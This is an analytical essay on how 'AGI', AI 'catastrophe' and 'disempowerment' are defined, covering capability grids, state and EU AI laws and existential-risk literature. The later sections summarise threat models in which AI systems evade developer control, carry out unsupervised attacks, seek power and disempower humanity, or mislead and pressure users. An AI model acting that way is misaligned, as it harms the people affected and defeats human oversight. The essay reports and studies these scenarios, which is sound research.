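In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone can control what a redefined word ends up meaning, because that depends on how a great many people use it, on its history, and on facts about the world that speakers may not know. He thinks we should keep trying to improve meanings anyway. The history of "AGI" supports his doubts. OpenAI published its definition in 2018, and eight years later its president was saying that people have their own definitions. Someone drafting a contract can control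 what "AGI" means in it, but can't control what newspapers mean by the term.

David Chalmers's method, from *Verbal Disputes* (2011), needs no new definition. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. If Ines and Paul may not say "AGI", they no longer disagree about their machine, only about who owes whom money. In the exchange in *Nature*, a factual question remains about how well language models cope with unfamiliar conditions. If a minister and a company are arguing about whether "AGI" needs a licence, a policy question remains. The method takes little effort and people should use it more often, but it can't help a judge whose statute already contains the word.

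### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both breadth and performance. It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. It should be based on what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, and it should describe stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

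The result is a grid in which the rows give levels of performance and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
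| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet |

Levels 2 and up compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English essays are judged only against those of people fluent in English. A general rating at a given level requires the system to reach that level on most cognitive tasks.

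The grid is simple, and it is more fruitful than the single word "AGI" in one way, because it can accommodate rival definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that the leading language models of that year were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues put that claim at level 1. Legg's definition fits level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits level 4. Two people who had been contradicting each other can therefore both be right about different levels. However, the grid's use of "AGI" is somewhat less similar to ordinary usage, since few people in 2023 would have called ChatGPT any kind of AGI, even "emerging" AGI.

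The levels are less exact than their percentiles suggest, because "most" tasks could mean only 51 percent of them. On that reading, a machine at the 95th percentile on 51 percent of tasks and useless at the rest is Expert AGI, while one at the 49th percentile on every task is only Emerging. The grid also does not list the tasks. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of mental abilities to test and says that existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

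Another difficulty is that the grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the grid treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. That objection seems right, because a system that can do a third of all mental tasks fits neither column.

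In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) dispute that the grid is just a common language. They call its exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, and point out that physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. Morris and colleagues do mention a reason, that robots lag behind, but this shows only that including physical work would delay the arrival of AGI, not that an intelligence could be general without being able to do such work.

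### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on which mental tests the same people tend to do well in. One list based on the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and builds its ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

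| Domain (each out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is the latest model in the published table. Both models scored zero on the storage tests, which include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

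Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weighting is only one possible choice. Long-term memory is a single ability in the list of 16 but counts as two of the ten domains here. If we merge those two and weight the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 61 percent and GPT-4's stays at about 28 percent.

A bigger problem is that strength in one domain offsets failure in another in the total score. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a case like this, call it a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each domain with the total.

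*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies stricter averages to the same domain scores. It raises each score to a power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest domains matter more, and in the limit only the weakest one counts. When the results are averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

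These figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the result zero whenever *p* is 0 or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 16 percent at *p* = 0. Replacing them with 1 percent instead would give about 39 percent. Fourati also argues that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but this is weak support for the method because the best score on those puzzles has since risen to about 95 percent. Fourati is still right that equally reasonable ways of combining the scores give much less than 57 percent.

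Of Carnap's requirements, the definition best meets fruitfulness, because the profile shows where a model is weak. It also exposes what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to hide a weakness. For instance, they feed a model huge amounts of text because it can't store new memories. But the theory behind the domains describes people, and people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories, a combination that hardly ever occurs in a healthy person. Aguilera Briones notes that nobody has shown that the adapted tests measure the same thing in machines as they do in people.

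The definition does less well on similarity to the ordinary concept of general intelligence. A full score requires mastery of every domain, which is more than a typical graduate could manage. Nobody doubts that a blind woman has general intelligence, but she would lose most or all of the 10 points for visual processing, and a machine with the same scores would not count as AGI.

The definition is also less exact than a score out of 100 suggests. It specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different estimates. They do, however, say in advance what total would count as AGI.

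### A procedure for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way of assessing definitions of AGI, called DAF-AGI, and not another definition. It borrows from design science, a research method whose product is a tool instead of a theory. The user takes a proposed definition and rates it low, partial or high on five criteria, with a written reason for each rating:

- whether it supplies a test that competent people could agree on;
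- whether it requires breadth, through a range of tasks that nobody can adjust after seeing the results;
- whether it makes clear if the system must act autonomously;
- whether it says whom or what the system has to match;
- whether its meaning stays comparable over time.

The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The user may not add the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is supposed to reveal.

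Aguilera Briones applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on task performance can support the claim if people accept the choice of tasks. A definition based on economic value leaves it undecided, because nobody has shown that the systems can replace most workers. The systems rate as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and neither the ten-domain definition nor Chollet's definition based on learning efficiency supports the claim. The comparison is useful because it shows that the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a demanding definition, while the claim relies on an easy one that only requires the machine to do better at some tasks.

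Carnap's requirements fit this proposal awkwardly, since the proposal doesn't determine whether anything is AGI. Aguilera Briones maps them onto the criteria; breadth and the standard of comparison, for example, serve similarity. The procedure is simple, and it should be fruitful for a government that has to decide whether to adopt somebody else's definition. Its exactness is doubtful because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring and no one has checked whether other users would give the same ratings. I doubt they would in every case. Aguilera Briones rates the ten-domain definition "high" for supplying a test whose results other people can reproduce, for example, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to differ.

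### The case against repair

W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested". People who apply such a word to something are praising it. What they praise has several parts, which rival groups weigh differently while claiming to follow the same admired example. Gallie thought these disputes could be reasonable and still never end.

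"AGI" fits much of this description. Calling a system AGI credits its makers with an achievement, and people weigh breadth, reliability and autonomy differently. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether rival definitions share an example in Gallie's sense, though human beings are an obvious candidate. If Gallie's account applies, no definition will persuade everyone, but people can still decide a contested question for a particular purpose. In 1928, for example, a US court ruled that Constantin Brancusi's abstract sculpture *Bird in Space* was a work of art, and so exempt from import duty, without ending the argument about what art is.

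*The Relativity of AGI* makes the more radical objection that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power and time the system may use. It also argues that very small changes in the mix of tasks can turn a system that qualifies into one that doesn't. In the worked example, if the threshold is 90 and the tasks that the 92 percent machine fails grow from 8 to 11 percent of the list, its score drops to 89 and it no longer qualifies. This is a good reason to publish the list, but such changes matter most for machines near the threshold. A machine that scores 97 would still qualify after any change that moved less than 7 percent of the weight.

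The paper's other main result is that no computer program could correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This is less of a problem for definitions than it sounds, because Ines and Paul only need to test one machine on a fixed list.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI", which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between those ideas hardly mattered when all real systems were far from meeting any definition of AGI, but the best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One person may use "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, another for a machine that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious copy of the human brain. All three may think they are discussing the same thing.

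Toner prefers to name the milestone that matters and say why. Her suggestions include AI that does all AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. The first is the clearest because it has a definite end point, when human researchers contribute nothing. "As adaptable as a person" has much the same problem as "AGI". She accepts "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, which she thinks is still distant enough for the term to be useful. One of her readers replied that this word is already losing its usefulness, as "AGI" did, and US federal agencies now have orders to use it for all kinds of AI.

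In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also called "AGI" "not very useful", seven months before Hendrycks helped to define it. They wanted policy to depend instead on three dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The two positions are compatible because the later definition is not presented as a measure of danger, so a system could score 57 percent under that definition and still help somebody make a virus.

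Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal for research. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, they argue that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about what is worth building, and that presenting this judgement as a technical matter keeps most people out of the decision. For example, a laboratory that aims at economically valuable work has less reason to build things nobody pays for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to have a say in which kinds of machine intelligence to pursue. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper from the same line of work, also objects to AGI as a goal.

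Medicine does well enough with health as its goal, even though "health" also involves value judgements. But medical researchers mostly work on particular diseases, and they can tell whether a treatment for malaria works without agreeing on what health is, so the comparison supports the critics. The term "AGI" may still be useful outside research. A lawyer with an old contract that mentions AGI, for example, will need some definition of it whatever researchers do.

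### A rough word at a distance

Toner's own account contains the best defence of the term "AGI". In the early 2000s, people used it to distinguish what they meant from spam filters and programs that read postcodes, and they didn't need a threshold for what counted as AGI to do that.

The choice of threshold for AGI matters more when AI is close to reaching it. Suppose three definitions of AGI require a system to do 80, 90 and 95 percent of professional tasks, and the share that the best system can do rises by two percentage points a year. If that share is 10 percent today, the thresholds are 35, 40 and 42.5 years away, and a student deciding whether to spend her career on AI safety can treat these as the same answer. If the share is 85 percent, the best system has already passed the first threshold and will reach the others in two and a half and five years. For a company about to sign a three-year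 contract that ends when AGI arrives, the definition then determines whether the contract ends immediately, ends six months early or runs its full term.

Whether the term "AGI" is precise enough depends on the decision being made as well as on the machines. Irving's drivers can head for "the Bay Area" for most of the journey, but they need an address before they leave the motorway. Even in 2026, a government can plan with the rough term if it would build the same power stations whether AGI means 80, 90 or 95 percent. But it has to specify the number if it would license machines at 95 percent and not at 80.

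## What counts as a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois count an AI risk as "catastrophic" only if it threatens more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. Forecasters who study the end of civilisation use the same word for the death of a tenth of humanity. Someone who says "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030" could mean either, and could decide which one only after the event.

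A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose that in March 2027 a small group uses an advanced AI model to attack the computers that run a city's water supply. By undisputed counts, the attack kills seventy people and causes $600 million in property damage.

### Three state laws with one definition

The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. (A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.) The harm also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

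1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

California's governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy the definition almost word for word. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois gives large developers another year to publish their safety frameworks.

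With 70 deaths, the invented attack passes the test of scale, so the money doesn't matter. The verdict depends on what the model did. If the attackers gave it a goal and left it alone, it carried out a cyberattack without oversight, and the event counts. If they directed every step and used the model as an adviser, it did none of the three things, and the event wouldn't count even with 7,000 deaths. (A lawyer might argue that a model tricked out of its safeguards has evaded its developer's control, but it would be more natural to say that the attackers evaded it.)

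The duty to report incidents makes this look stranger. Developers must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk, but also any loss of control of a frontier model that causes bodily injury. A developer would therefore have to tell California about an out-of-control model that broke someone's arm, but perhaps not about an attack that killed 70 people while humans closely supervised the model. These rules are defensible if the law is meant to watch for machines that act on their own, but they are a poor guide to what most people would call a catastrophe.

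Even specialists can overlook the third part of the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths, the weapons, the unsupervised crimes and the evasion of control as four alternatives, so by its account 70 deaths would be enough, however the model had behaved. It also gives the threshold as "50 or more people", where the statute requires more than 50.

Earlier bills would have treated the attack differently. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, including attacks for which a model had only supplied precise instructions. The invented attack could have qualified on financial damage alone, even with people in charge throughout. New York's legislature first set its threshold at 100 people, so 70 deaths would have been too few. According to *New York Finalizes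 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026. New York's politicians lowered the threshold from 100 people to just over 50 to match California, not in response to new evidence about disasters.

### From one death to the whole future

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several harms. A single death is enough, as is serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

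The EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

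The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" sets no numerical threshold for harm. It means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a "significant impact" on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act's *Recital 110* gives major accidents as an example, but also the spread of false or discriminatory content, so a systemic risk needn't threaten anyone's life. If attackers could have done the same harm with an older model, it is hard to say that the risk was specific to the most advanced ones.

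In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that an event causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is not a global catastrophe, while one causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage is. They said the definition was vague for anything in between, and saw no need yet for an exact cutoff.

So that forecasts could be scored, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk defined a catastrophe as a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying within it. That would now mean more than 800 million deaths. The median expert gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. The experts thought extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, was much less likely.

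Bostrom (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. *The Precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A disaster that killed billions of people would not qualify if the survivors eventually recovered, but a permanent loss of people's control over their future would qualify even if nobody died.

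| Definition | Harm required | Link to AI | Date | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | "Materially contribute", plus one of three behaviours | In force 2026 (California) and 2027 | Only if the model did one of the three things |
| EU: serious incident | One death, or any of several other harms | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | From August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models | Probably |
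| EU: systemic risk | "Significant impact" | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | From August 2025 | Unclear |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion | None | 2008 | No |
| Forecasting tournament: catastrophe | A tenth of humanity within five years | AI is the cause | 2022 | No |
| Bostrom and Ord: existential catastrophe | Permanent loss of long-term potential | None | 2013 and 2020 | No |

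### How much harm, to whom and over what period

The fifty-first death meets the state law's threshold, but it doesn't turn an accident into a catastrophe in any deeper sense. In a sorites series of events, each with one more death than the last, there would be no noticeable change at that threshold. The number of deaths is also only one of the dimensions involved, so "catastrophe" is more like "AGI" than like "tall", which depends only on height.

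Whether harm counts as a catastrophe can depend on how it is spread over time. The state laws count harm from a "single incident", so seven attacks that each kill ten people don't add up to a catastrophe, unless somebody argues that they were one campaign. The tournament's five-year window has a similar effect on a larger scale. A plague that killed 1.5 percent of humanity every year would never qualify, because it would kill only about 7 percent in any five years, though it would kill about a quarter of the original population in twenty years.

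Definitions also differ over whose losses matter. The deaths of all 9,000 people in an island nation would fall below Bostrom and Ćirković's vague range. California counts a serious injury the same as a death but excludes any fall in the value of shares, so a $20 billion drop in a company's stock market value would not count. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" might include machines. If machines replaced people and built something wonderful, that might not be an existential catastrophe under his definition. It would be more likely to count as one under Ord's, which concerns humanity.

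The EU also counts harms other than death and injury. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers only high-risk systems, includes cases where recruitment software excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. One ruined machine could meet that test, whereas the American laws require a billion dollars in damage.

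The state laws treat casualties and financial damage separately, so harm of one kind doesn't count toward the threshold for the other. An attack that killed or seriously injured 40 people and caused $600 million of damage would fall below both thresholds, though it would reach 80 percent of one and 60 percent of the other. Under a law that added the two percentages, the total would be 140 percent and the attack would count as catastrophic. Setting a threshold for each kind of harm still implies a rough exchange rate between them, whether or not it was meant as a price on life. In the state laws, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures imply $1 million per death at both ends of their range.

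### "Caused by AI" when people also acted

Every AI-assisted attack has human causes too. In an attack on a water system, for example, the attackers chose to do it, and the water company may have left old software running. So anyone defining "AI catastrophe" has to specify how much the AI must have contributed.

The Commission's draft guidance uses a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The guidance accepts indirect causes, such as a system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to give the wrong treatment. But it limits responsibility to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under a similar rule for general-purpose models, a company could argue that a particular attack was unforeseeable, while its critics could point to years of warnings about similar attacks.

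The but-for test is easy to pass when "concrete form" is taken strictly. If the attackers would have struck three months later without the AI and killed as many people, the deaths in March still depended on the AI. The test can also be too hard to pass. If two models had each supplied the same working plan, the attack would have gone ahead with only one of them, so neither would count as a cause under the test.

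Suppose investigators estimate that such an attack had a 50 percent chance of succeeding with the model's help and a 20 percent chance without it. If the model never made success less likely, the chance that this successful attack would have failed without it is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.60. Under a "more probable than not" rule, all 70 deaths count as caused by the AI. A rule that counts only the expected share gives 0.60 × 70 = 42 deaths, which is below the American threshold.

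The state laws use the phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. They exclude risks from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad kind of AI model that includes frontier models). A company can therefore defend itself by showing that the same instructions appear in a library book, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's bill originally required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a harder standard to meet. The amended Act dropped this wording but still allows a developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible.

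We cannot determine by measurement which of these tests is right. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people usually treat a free and deliberate human act as breaking the chain of causes. On this view, the attackers caused the deaths and the model was merely their tool. But someone who wants companies to guard against misuse has a good reason to count the model's contribution as well. The two sides may agree on what happened but disagree about a developer's duties to strangers.

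### Why data alone can't decide

"Catastrophe" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams's examples in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) include "coward" and "brutality". To call an act brutal is to describe it and also to condemn it. Similarly, to call 70 deaths a catastrophe is to say that many people were harmed and that this was bad enough to demand an unusual response. Casualty figures support the first claim, but they don't determine how much harm is enough to demand such a response.

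Scientists can still study catastrophes. Anna Alexandrova's *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018) defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical claim about causes or statistics in which at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because a researcher has to decide what well-being is before measuring it. "Faster releases of AI models make a catastrophe more likely" is also a mixed claim.

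Alexandrova thinks that such claims can be objective if researchers state their value judgements openly, check whether the result survives disagreement about them, and consult the people affected. The second step resembles the supervaluationist's test. If faster releases raise the chance of 51 deaths, of 10 million deaths and of extinction, then the claim that they make a catastrophe more likely is true on all three readings. If they raise only the chance of 51 deaths, perhaps because companies find and repair faults sooner, the speaker needs to say which kind of catastrophe she means.

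Values also affect how much evidence is enough, even when "catastrophe" is precisely defined. Richard Rudner's 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made this point, now called the argument from inductive risk. No evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

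Suppose the water company's records are incomplete, and investigators think there is a 0.30 probability that the model acted without supervision. If missing a real case is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, officials should treat the attack as catastrophic whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, which it does here. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 0.50, and officials should not treat the attack as catastrophic.

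Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability such as 0.30 and let somebody else decide. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports 0.30 has to accept that 0.30 is the right figure. He was correct, but this does little to weaken Jeffrey's proposal, since officials with different priorities can still draw their own conclusions from a published probability. Jeffrey's advice suits forecasters, but it doesn't help a company deciding whether to file an incident report. California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and New York's can start once the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that there was one. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to keep waiting for proof, which makes sense if missed incidents are worse than unnecessary reports.

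### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Definitions of existential catastrophe depend the most on value judgements. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk grew out of what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. (Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter a great deal.) They say that the standard definitions reflect this approach, because judging that humanity has lost its potential requires some view of what it ought to become.

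Bostrom's 2013 paper counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a state close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a world of ten billion healthy and contented people who kept roughly today's technology until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable could count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a triumph. Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group has built its hopes into a term that guides research and policy for everybody. They would prefer to study extinction separately from the ethics of what makes a future worth having, and to give the public more say in both.

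One reply is that people can oppose existential catastrophe without sharing these hopes. Ord argues that such a catastrophe would also betray past generations, who left us a project to continue, and harm people alive today. This reply is convincing for extinction, which almost every moral view condemns, but much less so for stagnation.

Ord's better reply is that "potential" needn't refer to any particular ideal. He thinks of it as the range of futures open to humanity, and hopes that people will one day reflect at length on which to choose. Bostrom likewise says that we may be confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we understand more. This makes the definition much less partisan but not neutral, because every decision closes some futures. A permanent ban on human genetic enhancement would close off many, and whether that is a drastic loss of potential or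 a wise precaution depends on what those futures were worth. Preferring to keep options open rather than settle for a good life now is also a value judgement.

Cremer and Kemp's alternative also has borderline cases, such as whether humanity is extinct if its only descendants are digital copies of human minds. But people with very different ideals can agree on nearly every case of extinction, which they can't do for lost potential.

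### Do values return with each new case?

Someone could accept all this and still think that values matter only in choosing the threshold. A town chooses between speed limits of 30 and 40 miles an hour partly by weighing lives against time, but it can measure a car's speed without doing so. On this view, legislators made a value judgement when they chose 50 people as the threshold, and coroners can determine whether an event meets it without making another.

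The opposing view is that classifying a new case still requires value judgments. John McDowell argued in 1981 that an outsider who had no sense of why a community admires or condemns certain acts couldn't work out how to apply its thick concepts to new acts. He could memorise past examples of brutality, but he would see no obvious pattern in them.

Values can also affect laboratory counts, before there is a total to compare with a legal limit. Heather Douglas gives an example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists reviewed the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and reached different counts of how many showed cancer. Some slides were borderline, and Douglas argued that a scientist who is more worried about missing a dangerous chemical has a reason to count them as cancer, while one who is more worried about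 needless regulation has a reason not to.

Which view is right depends on the words in the definition. Applying a threshold like "more than 50 people dead" takes very few value judgments, which is part of the appeal of numbers in law. But the state laws also use the terms "serious injury", "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight", which take more. Suppose the attackers left the model to work alone but read its log once a day. An official would have to decide what oversight is for before deciding whether this was meaningful oversight. If the purpose is to make sure that a person is responsible for the attack, a daily glance may be enough. If it is to make sure that somebody could have stopped the model in time, it probably isn't. Two careful officials with the same log and statute could therefore disagree about whether 70 deaths resulted from a catastrophic risk.

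## What counts as disempowerment

Disempowerment is the hardest of the three terms to apply because it may have no date, no count of victims and no obvious point of comparison. The invented attack on a city's water supply has seventy victims and happens on a known date, so the city can be compared with how it was the day before.

Disempowerment may have no date because people can lose control through many small handovers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single defining event. A ministry that lets AI take over one more minor task each month is moving along a sorites series, in which no single step clearly marks the loss of control. Many definitions also require the loss to be permanent, which nobody can observe. If Ines had predicted "permanent disempowerment by 2030", she and Paul could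 agree in 2031 that people had lost influence but would still have to guess whether people would ever regain it.

Disempowerment may also occur without its victims objecting. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) attributes weak resistance to a split between people whom automation already harms and people it will harm later, who underestimate the threat. But people who are content with a change also keep quiet, so a lack of objections is weak evidence for or against disempowerment.

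The third difficulty is choosing the baseline against which to measure a loss of power. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as the loss of people's "current autonomy and dominance" in relation to other beings and the environment. A Swiss voter currently has much more autonomy than a North Korean farmer. Someone who thinks people dominate other animals too much may also welcome losing some of that dominance.

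### Four definitions

AI Impacts' survey asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but did not define disempowerment. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of either outcome above 10 percent. Because the question combines the two, nobody can tell how much of that probability respondents assigned to disempowerment.

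*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-step argument about what could happen by 2070. In the fourth step, AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do more than $1 trillion of damage. In the fifth, their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and in the sixth, this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The fourth step has a dollar threshold but the fifth doesn't, and Carlsmith warns that his imprecise concepts could mislead. Separating the last two steps is useful because a reader can accept that people would lose power and deny that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith is worried about disempowerment that AI systems *impose* after people have lost control of them, and he doesn't assume that people should always keep power.

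*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without any AI trying to take it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, the same could happen to every government. People would be disempowered once they were "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

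The fourth definition, from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could mislead her about what lives there, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

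| Definition | Who loses power | What they lose | Must the loss be permanent? | Must AI impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | The human species | Up to the respondent | Yes | Not stated |
| Carlsmith | Nearly all of humanity | Power, with no stated threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | Command of resources and influence over outcomes | Yes, to be an existential catastrophe | No |
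| Sharma and colleagues | One person | Accurate beliefs, authentic values or fitting actions | No | No |

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the individual definition to 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

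A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated each of three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

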